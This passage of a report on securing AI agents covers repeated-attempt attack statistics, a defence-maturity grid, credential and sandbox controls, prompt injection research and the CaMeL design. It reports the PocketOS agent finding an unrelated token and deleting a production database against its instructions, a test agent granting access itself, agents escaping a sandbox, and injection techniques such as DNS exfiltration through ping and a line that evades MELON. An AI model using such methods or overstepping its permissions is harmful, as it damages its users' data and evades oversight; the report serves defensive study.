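Here *p* is 0.01 and *K* is 500, so the attacker succeeds with probability 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99.3%. The chance of success passes one half at the 69th email. To keep the overall chance below 1%, the filter could miss no more than about one email in 50,000.

Nguyen and colleagues caution that the formula may not fit adaptive attacks or requests that differ in difficulty. The table shows how much the result depends on assuming independence. In every row, the attacker's first attempt has an average success rate of 1%.

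| Assumption | Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| All attempts are independent | 500 | 99.3% |
| The attacker resends one email, and the filter always gives it the same verdict | 500 | 1% |
| The attacker repeats one attack, and some attacks work far better than others | 500 | About 33% |
| The attacker learns, and the success rate doubles after every ten failures | 50 | About 96% |

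The third row uses a method from *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026), which treats the success probability of each harmful request as unknown. If that probability follows a beta distribution with parameters α and β, the chance of at least one success in *N* attempts is 1 − B(α, β + *N*)/B(α, β), where B is the beta function. The illustrative values α = 0.1 and β = 9.9 give an average success probability of 1%, with most attacks almost never working and a few working quite often. An attacker who repeats a single attack has probably picked one that almost never works. If the attacker instead switches to a new, unrelated attack each time, the chance of at least one success returns to 99.3%.

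The last row uses an invented rate of learning. With independent attempts, 50 emails would give the attacker only about a 39% chance.

Published results also differ from what the simple formula predicts. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reproduces results for two Anthropic models. Attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 5 on 0.2% of first attempts and in 2.0% of cases within 15 attempts. For the earlier Opus 4.8, the figures were 0.5% and 5.5%. If attempts were independent, the rates within 15 would have been about 3.0% and 7.2%. In the graphical test that VentureBeat describes, the success rate against Opus 4.6 rose from 17.8% on the first attempt to 78.6% after 200, whereas independent attempts would have been almost certain to succeed by then. Attacks probably failed almost every time in some scenarios and succeeded quickly in others.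 A company therefore can't work out the effect of 500 attempts from a single-attempt rate, and should ask for results at several attempt counts.

Even if every attack in a test fails, the defence may still be vulnerable. In Anthropic's test of auto mode, all 720 attempts failed. If those attempts were independent, a true success rate of 0.4% would still be consistent with this result, and at that rate an attacker with 500 attempts would have a chance of well over 80% of succeeding at least once.

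A deterministic limit can make a probabilistic control more useful. If the company blocks a sender after five hostile emails, the attacker's chance of success falls from 99.3% to 4.9%, assuming the attempts are independent. But the limit has to hold when the attacker opens new accounts, or each account will allow five more attempts.

### What researchers have tested

A rating also depends on the quality of the evidence. Baek and colleagues examined 22 studies that carried out attacks on agents and released at least one public artifact, such as code, attack prompts, test cases or evaluation scripts. They also examined 11 benchmarks, but ten came from work already among the 22 studies, so the benchmarks add little independent evidence.

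The studies concentrate on prompt injection, jailbreaks, memory poisoning and attacks through tools. Sixteen tested single agents and six tested groups. Ten of the 11 benchmarks cover only single agents. Researchers gave less attention to attacks that persist between sessions, ways an agent or attacker might mislead human supervisors, and failures in systems that many agents share.

The amount of testing varies widely. One benchmark contains 1.8 million attacks on 22 leading models in 44 scenarios, while TAMAS, the only multi-agent benchmark in the group, has 300 hostile tasks. The benchmarks largely neglect lasting attacks, though AgentLAB partly covers them by planting malicious memories in one phase and testing whether the agent acts on them in a later scenario.

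Results from one arrangement of agents may not carry over to another. Chains, in which each agent passes its work to the next, were especially vulnerable to the altered messages in AiTM, but in MAMA they were generally among the arrangements that leaked less personal data. The attackers had different powers in the two studies, so neither study shows whether chains are safe in general.

Even in the seven studies that tested a defence, the attacker may not have adapted to it. Baek and colleagues describe adaptive testing as limited but don't count how many studies did it. They ask researchers to report the attacker's knowledge, access and budget, and whether the attacker adapted to the defence. They also recommend testing whole sequences of actions, because an agent can break a security rule through a series of steps that are each permitted.

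Baek and colleagues excluded studies without public artifacts, so research missing from their sample may still exist. Public code doesn't show that anyone has reproduced a result, and an agent may behave differently if its memory, tools or permissions change. A large number of studies on a threat also doesn't show that the evidence is mature. Baek and colleagues give no overall maturity score, and they list how to assess evidence consistently as an open question.

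### A four-level scale

The following scale combines these sources, and no standards body has adopted it. It has four levels instead of NASA's nine because the evidence on agents rarely supports finer distinctions.

| Level | Evidence | How far to rely on the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Established | Engineers understand the failure, test for it routinely and have a standard to audit against. The defence has withstood determined attackers in real use. | Rely on it after checking the installation |
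| Partial | The defence reduces the risk in real use, but adaptive attackers sometimes get through, or important tests or standards are missing. | Use it and plan for failures |
| Experimental | The defence has worked in a laboratory or a small trial, with little adaptive testing. | Try it, but don't depend on it |
| None | No defence has worked even in a laboratory, or nobody can yet test whether one works. | Withhold access where the loss would be unacceptable |

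The question about adaptive attacks doesn't apply to an honest mistake, so the team can use a measured error rate instead. A misaligned agent might itself search for a way around the defence, so the question does apply to it.

NASA rates a system by its least mature element, and the same rule suits a defence that needs all its parts to work. An approval step, for example, needs both software that pauses the agent's action and a person who reads the request. If the person approves nearly every request, the approval step is at best partial, even if the software is established.

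When separate layers of defence can each prevent the same loss, an attacker has to defeat all of them, so a company can use the highest of their ratings for that loss. For example, if a filter and a block on outgoing connections can each prevent the theft of customer records, the company can use the higher of the two ratings for theft. The connection block doesn't stop an attacker from making the agent delete files, so the company can use only the filter's rating for that loss.

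### Combining maturity with the horizon

The grid, also a synthesis, combines the four levels with the deployment horizon. A trigger is the event that makes the risk real, such as a company switching on memory or the release of a model with a particular capability.

| Maturity of the defence | Risk already present | Trigger still ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Established | Apply now | Build before the trigger |
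| Partial | Contain and limit | Build before the trigger |
| Experimental | Contain and limit | Research and watch |
| None | Contain and limit | Research and watch |

**Apply now** covers the mailbox agent's unneeded access to payroll files. The company already knows the remedy, so it gains nothing by waiting for better research.

**Contain and limit** covers hostile emails to the same agent. The company can install a filter, but it should assume that some attacks will succeed and limit the damage each could do. It might cap refunds, restrict which addresses the agent can email, or reserve irreversible actions for staff. The less mature the defence, the tighter these limits need to be, and the company may decide not to give the agent the task at all.

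**Build before the trigger** suits the company that plans to connect a second agent in eighteen months. Engineers already know how to authenticate messages between programs, so the company can require working authentication before launch. If a defence is only partial, the company also has to prepare limits in advance, because the risk will move to "contain and limit" as soon as it arises.

**Research and watch** suits the risk of covert sabotage when a company has seen no sign of it. An AI developer might build tests and prototypes, while a small business would mostly follow other people's work. Both should name an event that would prompt a new decision, such as a published capability rating, and make someone responsible for checking for it.

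The right-hand column applies only if there is still time to develop the defence. When slack is negative, as it is for covert sabotage under the late-2026 forecast, an organisation should start developing the defence immediately, if it can, and plan the restrictions it will need until the defence is ready.

### Several ratings for one risk

A company can easily misuse the grid by giving each risk a single rating. Even with safeguards, the graphical attack on Opus 4.6 had succeeded 57.1% of the time by the 200th attempt, while the coding attack had never succeeded. An average of the two results would not accurately describe either agent. The company should rate a defence for a particular agent, attacker and loss, even if this puts prompt injection in two cells.

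Ratings also go out of date quickly. Experts told GAO that a readiness rating stays valid for one to six months, depending on how fast the technology changes. A new model may improve a defence, as Opus 5 did in the tests above, or make it worse, and a newly published attack can lower a rating overnight.

GAO warns that contractors may overstate the maturity of their technology, especially before they win a contract, and recommends an independent assessment team. A company buying a filter has the same reason to look for tests by someone other than the seller. Independent assessors will still sometimes disagree, because even the choice of a "relevant environment" for testing depends on the application, as NASA acknowledges.

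The grid also doesn't show how large the loss would be or how much the defence would cost. A leaked lunch menu and a leaked customer database can fall in the same cell, so the company still has to set priorities within each cell.

The company could record the mailbox agent's filter as "partial" against outsiders who want customer records and can send up to 500 emails. The entry would include the model version, the tools the agent can use, the test results and the date. The company would review the entry after three months, or sooner if it changed the model, added a tool or learned of a new attack.

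## Risks with established engineering answers

Some defences are more mature than the mailbox agent's filter because engineers developed them for ordinary software long before agents existed. They address excessive permissions, long-lived or shared credentials, missing isolation, open network access, compromised tools and packages, irreversible actions, and missing logs. An accident in April 2026 involved several of these weaknesses.

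### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS is a small company whose software handles bookings and payments for car rental firms. On 24 April 2026 it had a coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, at work on a routine task in its staging environment, where developers test changes before customers see them. The company's founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, describes what followed:

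1. The agent ran into a credential mismatch and set out to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider.
2. It searched for a credential that would let it do so, and found an API token in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web domains.
3. Railway did not limit tokens to particular operations, so this one could also delete volumes. Crane had not known that.
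4. The agent sent one deletion request, and Railway's system carried it out without asking for confirmation.
5. The volume held the live customer database. Railway stored the volume's backups in the same volume, so they disappeared too. The deletion took nine seconds.

The newest backup Crane could restore was three months old. The next morning, customers arrived at the counters of rental firms that had no record of their bookings. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports that the outage lasted 30 hours. PocketOS eventually got its data back, according to The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database in 9 seconds"*.

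Written instructions told Cursor's agent not to run destructive commands unless a user asked for them. When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it produced a text saying it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. The Verge advises caution about details from the chatbot itself. Crane's account is also one side of a dispute, since he wrote it after contacting lawyers and while Railway was still investigating. But no attacker was involved, and whatever the agent's reasons, several ordinary controls could have stopped the deletion or made it easy to reverse.

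### Excessive permissions

An agent's access tends to grow after launch. Kovalsky, in *The First Federal Guidance on AI Agents Is Here*, calls this authority drift. The agent inherits the rights of each system it connects to, developers attach new tools, and nobody reviews its total access as long as the agent does its job.

The remedy is least privilege, which ordinary software can enforce at each tool call. The harness passes the model's request to a policy engine, a program that checks the tool, the target and the user against written rules. Under a default-deny policy, the engine blocks any request that no rule allows. The mailbox agent might have a rule that lets it look up orders for the customer who wrote in. A request to change an order would then fail even if nobody had thought to forbid it. Help Net Security reports that the guidance from Amazon Web Services and SANS ranks default-deny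 at the tool call as the most critical design pattern for agent security.

At PocketOS, a rule that covered only named tools would have missed the deletion request, because Cursor's agent contacted Railway from a command line. Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority* describes a test agent meant to file access requests. When a tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was away and the deadline was the next day, the agent skipped the request and tried to grant access itself. The proposed fix is to authorise one action at a time. An employee confirms a request to view one dashboard, and the request system accepts one matching submission if it arrives before the authority expires.

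Least privilege can't prevent misuse of access that the task requires. An agent that pays invoices may pay a false one, so the company also needs a spending limit.

### Long-lived and shared credentials

Many access tokens work for anyone who holds them. NIST's August 2026 post *Back to the Future* warns that people often leave such tokens unprotected in configuration files and logs. Employees also give agents their own passwords, which makes it hard to tell afterwards who did what.

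In August 2025, attackers stole the OAuth tokens of Drift, an AI sales agent that Salesloft connected to its customers' Salesforce accounts. Kovalsky reports that they used the tokens to take data from more than 700 organisations, then searched that data for more credentials. According to Kolhe's *Identity and Authorization* (2026), the tokens had stayed active for months after the work they were needed for had ended.

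A company can instead give each agent its own identity and issue it a token for one task, which expires soon after the task ends. Existing standards can restrict the token further. Rich Authorization Requests can limit it to one action on one resource, such as changing a web domain. DPoP requires the agent to prove with each request that it holds a private key, so a thief who copies only the token can't use it. Short-lived tokens would have limited the Drift theft to work still in progress. A token restricted to domains would have stopped the PocketOS deletion, but Railway didn't offer one. In September, NIST (2026) issued final guidelines on protecting tokens that auditors can check against.

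None of this stops an agent from misusing its own token while the token is valid. Companies also lose track of credentials. Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents* reports that the Kantara Initiative, an industry group for digital identity, lists identities that remain after an agent is retired among the main risks. Consumer services have a harder problem, because a shop may be unable to tell a customer from an agent that logs in with the customer's password. NIST describes work on separate credentials for consumers' agents as early-stage.

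### Missing isolation and open networks

Many developers run an agent on their own computer, under their own account. The agent can then open the developer's files, use saved passwords and connect to any system the developer can reach.

A sandbox removes that access by holding only the task's files. In their October 2026 practices, NIST, NSA and CISA recommend strict network allowlists and infrastructure that operators discard after one task, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. A monitored gateway handles all outgoing connections and blocks any to a destination that isn't on the allowlist. A sandbox with only the staging code would not have included PocketOS's stray token. Even if it had, the gateway could have blocked the call to Railway.

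An agent can send data out or reach the internet through a command or service that was allowed for another purpose. In an attack on Anthropic's Claude Code, hidden instructions in a code file led the agent to read secret keys and run "ping", a command that checks whether another computer responds. Claude Code required human approval for many commands that could send data out, but not for this one. Before ping contacts a computer, it looks up the address for that computer's name. The attacker's instructions put the stolen data in the name, so the lookup sent the data to the attacker's server. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, NVIDIA and several universities, analyses this attack and ten others. It also explains how OpenAI's agents reached the open internet from a test environment through a shared service meant for downloading packages.

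Isolation is also harder to restore after an incident. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, participants at a NIST workshop pointed out that disconnecting one machine may not stop an agent with access to several online services. The company has to revoke the agent's credentials as well.

### Compromised tools and packages

A coding agent may install dozens of packages that strangers wrote, and each runs with the permissions of the agent's environment. An attacker can publish a malicious package under a plausible name or take over a popular one. Tools give attackers a second route, because the model reads a tool's description to learn how to use it. If an attacker alters the description to request a password with each query, the model may supply one.

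The established answer is to approve a particular version of a file and record its cryptographic fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The harness recomputes the fingerprint before each use and refuses the file if it doesn't match. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) points out that web browsers can check third-party scripts this way.

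A matching fingerprint shows that nobody has changed the file since its approval, but the file may have been malicious from the start. Similarly, a digital signature proves who published something, not whether it is safe. If the tool runs on a supplier's server, the supplier can change its behaviour without changing any file the company holds. The company should therefore isolate tools from one another and give each only the access it needs. TechRadar's list of outside victims of the AI laboratories' incidents in 2026 includes a security vendor and 14 other systems that installed a malicious package.

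### Irreversible actions

An agent can finish a destructive action before anyone notices it has begun, so a company needs a way to reverse or delay it. Backups should be kept in storage that can't be accessed with the agent's credentials and that nobody can overwrite. If PocketOS had copied its database to a separate account every hour, it would have lost at most an hour's bookings. A provider can also hide deleted data for a week before erasing it, which gives the owner time to object.

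For actions that no backup can reverse, such as sending an email or a payment, the system can require confirmation that only a person can give. Crane's suggestions include making the user type the volume's name, but an agent that can read the name can also type it. Biometric Update recommends a passkey tap or a biometric check for high-risk requests.

Approval requests need to be rare to avoid approval fatigue. NIST compares this fatigue to attacks in which criminals flood an employee with login prompts until the employee approves one.

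### Missing logs

When an agent uses an administrator's account, the log shows that the account granted someone access, but not which employee asked for it or that an agent was involved.

A useful record includes the agent, the person it acted for, the permission it used and the result. OAuth Token Exchange supports this by letting an agent act for a person under its own identity, with both identities recorded. The agent's environment should be able to add entries but never change them. In the TechRadar opinion piece, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga recommends also relying on the receiving system's own log, which the agent doesn't write. At PocketOS, for example, Railway's record of the deletion request would be better evidence than the agent's explanation.

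Logs help stop an action only if a person or program is monitoring them. The guidance from Amazon Web Services and SANS calls for at least 30 days of data on an agent's normal behaviour before a team tunes its alarms, so detection is weakest in the agent's first month. Logs also show what happened more clearly than why it happened, and investigators can't always reproduce an incident because a model's output varies.

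### NIST's ten tenets

*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 27 October 2026) sets out ten tenets for systems that identify agents and control their access. According to Biometric Update's summary, the tenets together require each agent to have its own accountable identity, separate from the people and systems it works for and traceable to whoever launched it. Its access must be minimal, temporary and revocable, and people must become involved when the stakes rise. The system must keep what an agent is permitted to do separate from what it tries to do, and must record the agent's actions in a trail that the agent can't alter and that reveals any tampering.

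NIST intends the tenets to work in combination, and gives the confused deputy as an example. Suppose an email persuades the mailbox agent to change a supplier's bank account. Four of the requirements bear on the request:

- **Delegation:** the agent's credential shows that it acts for the customer service team, so the finance system doesn't mistake it for a member of its own staff.
- **Least privilege:** the credential covers order lookups and replies, and no changes to suppliers' records.
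- **Policy separation:** the rules sit outside the model, so nothing in the email can rewrite them.
- **Deterministic decisions:** the finance system refuses the request however the attacker words the email.

If the company omitted policy separation, for instance, the email might persuade the agent to widen its own permissions first.

NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet every tenet. Its August post indicates some of the gaps. Transaction Tokens, a specification for reducing an agent's rights each time it passes work to another agent, is still in development, as are standards for identifying programs across several organisations' systems. Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* quotes Ryan Galluzzo, who co-wrote the tenets, as saying that standards are normally "in a much more mature place" when NIST's cybersecurity centre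 starts this kind of project. The centre plans to test commercial products in its laboratory and publish a practice guide with example designs. Until then, a company can audit its tokens and access rules against existing standards, but it has no complete standard for an agent's identity.

### The case for securing agents with old principles

Christodorescu and colleagues argue that computer security already has the right approach to unreliable components. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, by an overlapping group, develops this argument. An operating system doesn't trust the programs it runs, so a small trusted part of the system checks every action they request against a policy. The paper proposes treating the model the same way. Developers may still train it to resist attacks, but security must not depend on that training.

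The approach rests on five principles, all of which predate agents. The first is least privilege. The second, tamper resistance, means untrusted programs can't alter the trusted part. The third, complete mediation, means no request bypasses the check. The fourth, secure information flow, means secrets can't reach places that aren't cleared to receive them, even through a series of permitted steps. The fifth is that designers should expect people to misread prompts and misconfigure rules.

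*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* analyses eleven real attacks on products from companies including Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, all of which violated secure information flow. The summary table lists six as violations of least privilege, and the discussion of an attack on ChatGPT's memory adds a seventh. This shows that the principles describe a wide range of failures. It is weaker evidence that applying them would have prevented the attacks, because the researchers chose the attacks and worked out the remedies afterwards, without building the defences and testing them against attacks.

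Critics object that a sufficiently capable agent will find a way out of any enclosure, and the escape of OpenAI's agents seems to support them. The paper argues that OpenAI's enclosure broke the principles, because the package service could make outside connections that nobody checked. That explanation is fair, but one could give the same explanation after any escape. An enclosure that followed the principles and contained capable agents for a long time would be stronger evidence that they work.

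The paper's best argument is that engineers can tighten permissions over time without weakening earlier protections. If they remove a permission and change nothing else, every action that was forbidden before remains forbidden. Retraining a model gives no such guarantee, because a model that has learned to resist one attack may become more vulnerable to another.

### Where the principles don't carry over

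The same researchers explain why the old methods don't fully transfer to agents. A phone app's developer knows what the app is for and requests a fixed set of permissions, and an analyst can read the code to see whether the app needs them. An agent has no fixed program to analyse, because it works out its steps as it goes, starting from a request in ordinary language.

Christodorescu and colleagues describe a user who tells a browser agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a service for managing code. The right policy would let the agent only open that issue and write in the comment box. The user then asks for a summary of the issue. The agent no longer needs to write, but if the issue depends on another one, the agent may need to read that one too. The system could erase the agent's context and derive a new policy from scratch, which is safe but loses useful information. If it keeps the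 context, text from the web page may influence the new policy. NIST raised the same difficulty in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), where it asked how to set least privilege for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict.

A second model could write the policy for each task. Ordinary software would then enforce the policy exactly, but the policy might be wrong. Checking it would require showing that its rules permit the same actions as the user's request in every situation. No program can fully prove this, because a request such as "don't share anything sensitive" doesn't define "sensitive". *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* leaves this as an open research problem.

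Engineers also have to choose where to enforce the rules. A browser agent acts through clicks and keystrokes, and a rule about clicks can't easily distinguish posting a harmless comment from deleting something. A research system called ceLLMate instead checks the messages that the browser sends to the website, where the two actions look different. ceLLMate needs information from the website's developers to interpret these messages.

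Information flow is the hardest principle to apply. Conventional systems attach labels such as "secret" or "untrusted" to data and update them as a program combines the data. Nobody can reliably tell which parts of a model's input affected its output, so the safe rule gives the output every label in the input:

L(output) = L₁ ∪ L₂ ∪ … ∪ Lₙ

If an agent has read a payroll file and a public web page, its summary of the web page counts as both secret and untrusted. The system would then stop the agent from emailing the summary, even though it is harmless. After a long session, nearly everything carries every label, so the labels no longer help. People can approve exceptions, but then they have to answer more prompts.

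These limits affect some agents much more than others. The mailbox agent does the same few things every day, so engineers can write its rules in advance, much as they would for an app. A general assistant, which might book a flight in the morning and edit a contract in the afternoon, needs a policy that changes with each task. A company can therefore make an old defence more effective by giving an agent a narrower job.

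### Controls that exist and controls in use

A defence can be mature even if few companies use it. Zuplo's *What Regulators Now Expect From AI Agents* reports 2026 survey figures from Kiteworks, which sells data-security products. Of respondents, 63% could not enforce limits on the purposes for which agents use their access, 60% could not quickly stop a misbehaving agent, and 55% could not isolate AI systems from the wider network. Both companies benefit from alarming numbers, and the survey may not measure what a careful technical audit would. The figures still suggest that many organisations lack controls that engineers have known how to build for years.

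A survey by another vendor, the identity company Okta, offers a partial explanation. More than three-quarters of the North American developers and senior leaders surveyed said their companies were building or already running agents. Only 22.1% of the organisations pursuing such systems were progressing at their intended speed, according to Help Net Security's *Most consumers aren’t ready to let AI agents shop unsupervised* (2026). Respondents blamed the slow progress on a shortage of engineers and on identity systems that can't support agents' access. An Okta executive warned that teams in this position tend to build makeshift workarounds.

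In the test *D* + *R* > *T*, these controls have a *D* close to zero, because somebody has already developed and tested them. *T* is also zero, because the risks are already present. That leaves *R*, the time to roll out the controls, which may depend partly on suppliers. Restricted tokens are standard elsewhere, but Crane reports that Railway's customers had asked for them for years. PocketOS could have changed providers, kept all of Railway's tokens away from the agent, or stored its own backups elsewhere. A risk register should therefore record whether a control is running and when someone last tested it, as well as how mature the defence is.

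### Their place on the grid

The next table shows each risk's rating on the four-level scale. The ratings are a synthesis, and they apply only if the company has installed the control correctly.

| Risk | The defence is established when | It rates lower when |
|---|---|---|
| Excessive permissions | The task is fixed and the rules cover every route | Software has to work out what each new task requires |
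| Long-lived or shared credentials | A company issues short-lived tokens to its own agents | Consumers give agents their passwords |
| Missing isolation | The sandbox holds no keys and the model can't break out | A model has advanced hacking abilities |
| Open network access | A gateway checks every connection, including address lookups | An approved service can pass data on |
| Compromised tools and packages | The company has reviewed a fixed version and runs it itself | The tool runs on a supplier's server |
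| Irreversible actions | A backup outside the agent's reach can restore the data | The action is a payment, a message or a disclosure |
| Missing logs | A separate store records each action | Investigators need to know why the model acted |

Cases in the middle column belong under "apply now", because these risks begin on the day a company gives an agent access. Cases in the right-hand column belong under "contain and limit", where the company might, for example, withhold the payment tool or keep a general assistant out of the contracts folder. In guidance that the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security also publishes, the six agencies go further and advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks.

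For a company with a single agent, the risks of one agent passing its rights to another arise later, when it adds a second. The standards for passing on rights are unfinished, so the company should wait to launch the second agent until it has a working way to limit what the first can delegate. A backup in a separate account needs no new standard, and PocketOS could have set one up before it gave Cursor any work.

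## Risks in use today with only partial defences

A company can keep its email agent out of the payroll files, but the agent still has to read email from strangers. Tight permissions limit the damage a hostile email can do, but it can still cause the agent to misuse the access it has. Saved notes and messages from other agents can carry the same kind of attack, and the employee who approves the agent's actions may not notice it.

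### Why prompt injection persists

A filter can learn to recognise a crude injection that tells the agent to ignore its previous instructions. More effective injections read like routine office instructions. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) gives an example, produced by an automated search, that told the agent a new company policy required it to log every rescheduled meeting by deleting a temporary tracking file. Another injection told an agent that posting in a channel required a one-time credential check, which began with inviting an outsider to the company's workspace.

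Both texts presented the harmful action as a step in the user's task, and neither contained an instruction to abandon that task. Real companies have odd rules too, so the wording alone isn't enough to identify the attack.

The attack is also easy to carry out at scale. Anthropic points out that an attacker doesn't need to choose a victim, because the same email can go to a thousand inboxes and compromise every agent that is vulnerable to it.

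### Marking, training and classifiers

Developers have tried to help models recognise hostile text in several ways. The simplest is to mark the input, as in spotlighting, so that the model can distinguish trusted text from untrusted text. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside text so that the model still follows the request. Developers can also train the model on examples of attacks so that it learns to ignore them, or add a classifier, a separate model that reads incoming text and blocks anything that resembles an injection.

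In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested twelve published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks. Most had reported attack success rates near zero, but those results came from tests using fixed lists of known attacks or weak automated attacks. The team's automated attackers wrote a text, tried it, scored the result and used the score to improve the text. The team also held a contest with more than 500 people.

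The adaptive search beat most of the defences more than 90% of the time. It succeeded in over 95% of cases against spotlighting and prompt sandwiching, which fixed attacks had beaten as little as 1% of the time. For MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, the attack success rate rose from 2% to 96%. Three of the four classifiers missed more than 90% of attacks, and the fourth, PIGuard, missed 71%.

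Attackers who know how a defence called MELON works can evade it. MELON runs the agent a second time, asking it only to summarise what its tools returned. If the agent makes the same tool call in both runs, MELON flags the call as caused by the outside text. One attacker added a line to that text telling any system that was only summarising to skip the instructions. The agent then didn't make the malicious call in the second run, and the attacks succeeded 95% of the time.

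Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers advantages that real attackers often lack, including plenty of computing power and, for the classifiers, the confidence score after each attempt. But the results don't depend only on computing power. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human contestants together succeeded every time. The team still recommends classifiers as one layer of defence, because they are easy to add and stop unsophisticated attacks.

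### What has changed since 2025

Nasr and colleagues argued that training on a fixed set of attacks would keep failing. In earlier work on image recognition, models had become meaningfully resistant only when researchers generated new attacks during training. OpenAI now trains its models against an automated attacker called GPT-Red. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that resistance to indirect injections in the company's own test rose from 96.23% to 99.79%.

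Outside tests show the same trend. Gray Swan, a security company, runs public contests in which people attack AI agents, then builds a benchmark from the attacks that transfer best between models. Attackers succeeded within 15 attempts per scenario 8.5% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% of the time against its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic reported 1.0% for Claude Fable 5.1 on a slightly different set of attacks, also in September. The two companies' models ran with different safeguards, so the figures don't rank them exactly. On an earlier Gray Swan benchmark, Claude Opus 4.5 had failed 33.6% of the time within ten attempts, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* from November 2025.

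A benchmark figure can get worse without any change to the model. In July, Claude Opus 5 had a 2.0% failure rate within 15 attempts. Its rate rose to 4.8% in September, after Anthropic added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to the results it reports. Anthropic had also changed how it ran the test, so the new attacks may not explain the whole rise.

Gray Swan also has an automated attacker, Shade, that refines its attacks through trial and error. Gray Swan trains Shade on the test scenarios against earlier Claude models, then runs it unchanged against newer ones. For coding agents, Anthropic published results for an older version of Shade and a stronger one that had trained longer on more varied attacks. The table shows these results alongside Anthropic's tests of agents that use a computer screen or a browser. All the models had extended reasoning on.

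| Setting | Model | Added safeguards | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios with a success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, older attacker | Opus 5 | None | 2.68% | 27 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | Opus 5 | None | 90.93% | 40 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | Opus 5 | Classifiers on tool results | 18.21% | 40 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | Fable 5.1 | None | 56.87% | 38 of 40 |
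| Coding, stronger attacker | Fable 5.1 | Classifiers on tool results | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |
| Computer screen | Fable 5.1 | None | 0.07% | 2 of 14 |
| Browser | Fable 5.1 | None | 2.64% | 10 of 110 |
| Browser | Fable 5.1 | Auto mode | 0% | 0 of 110 |

The first two rows matter most for anyone rating a defence. With the same model and scenarios, a better attacker raised the success rate from 2.68% to over 90%. Anthropic calls the stronger test highly permissive because the attacker had practised on the same scenarios used in the test and had 200 attempts at each. A real attacker rarely knows the target so well, and repeated failures may give them away. But the test that produced the 2.68% figure was equally permissive.

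The classifiers cut the attacker's success rate against Fable 5.1 from 56.87% to 12.80%, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios.

The Fable 5.1 results also show an unexpected weakness in how Anthropic's filters against misuse handle requests about hacking. When a filter detects such a request, it can pass it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the stronger coding test, every successful attack came through the older model, and none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a success. This suggests that Fable 5.1 resists attacks better, but the filters may have diverted the most aggressive attacks and left it with easier ones. A company that uses such a product is exposed to any attack that works on the weakest model that may answer.

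The screen result is much better than in February, when Opus 4.6 failed on 17.8% of first attempts in a similar test, according to VentureBeat. The browser result of zero with auto mode is weaker evidence than it looks, because the testers wrote the attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7, and didn't adapt them to Fable 5.1 or to auto mode. These figures are as of September, and Anthropic and OpenAI both released newer models in November.

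### How CaMeL works

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2025, keeps outside text away from the model that decides what to do, so it doesn't depend on a model recognising an attack. For example, if a user asks an agent to read Bob's latest email and send him the report he wants, the model that decides what to do doesn't see the email.

1. A "privileged" model receives the request and a description of the available tools. It never sees the email.
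2. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python, which fetches the email, finds the name of the report, fetches that report and sends it to Bob. The program fixes which tools the agent may call and in what order.
3. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. When the program needs to understand the email, a second, "quarantined" model reads it and returns the name of the report. This model has no tools, so a hidden command to delete files has no effect.
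4. The interpreter labels each piece of data with its source and with who may read it. CaMeL's designers call these labels capabilities. The report's name came from the email, so it carries the email's label, as does anything computed from it.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy. If hidden text led the quarantined model to name the salary report, the program would be about to send Bob the wrong file. A policy that files may go only to people entitled to read them would stop it.

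*CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that separating the two models prevents an attacker from changing the agent's sequence of actions, while the labels prevent misuse of data within an action already in the plan.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines the first protection more exactly. An agent has control-flow integrity if trusted information alone determines its plan, where a plan is a program that specifies every possible sequence of tool calls. Outside data may still determine which branch of the program runs. For example, if the plan is to accept an invitation when the calendar is free and decline it otherwise, a false calendar entry can make the agent decline, but it can't make the agent do anything that isn't in the plan.

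### What CaMeL costs

*SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing defence, reports a test of CaMeL on the full AgentDojo benchmark. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks (30%). It completed 59 under the competing defence, which let a few attacks through. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) quotes a completion rate of 67% from the original CaMeL research. The 30% figure may be too low, because SecureClaw's developers had to adapt CaMeL's code to their own set-up and had an interest in the comparison. A company should measure how much CaMeL reduces the completion rate on its own tasks before relying on either figure.

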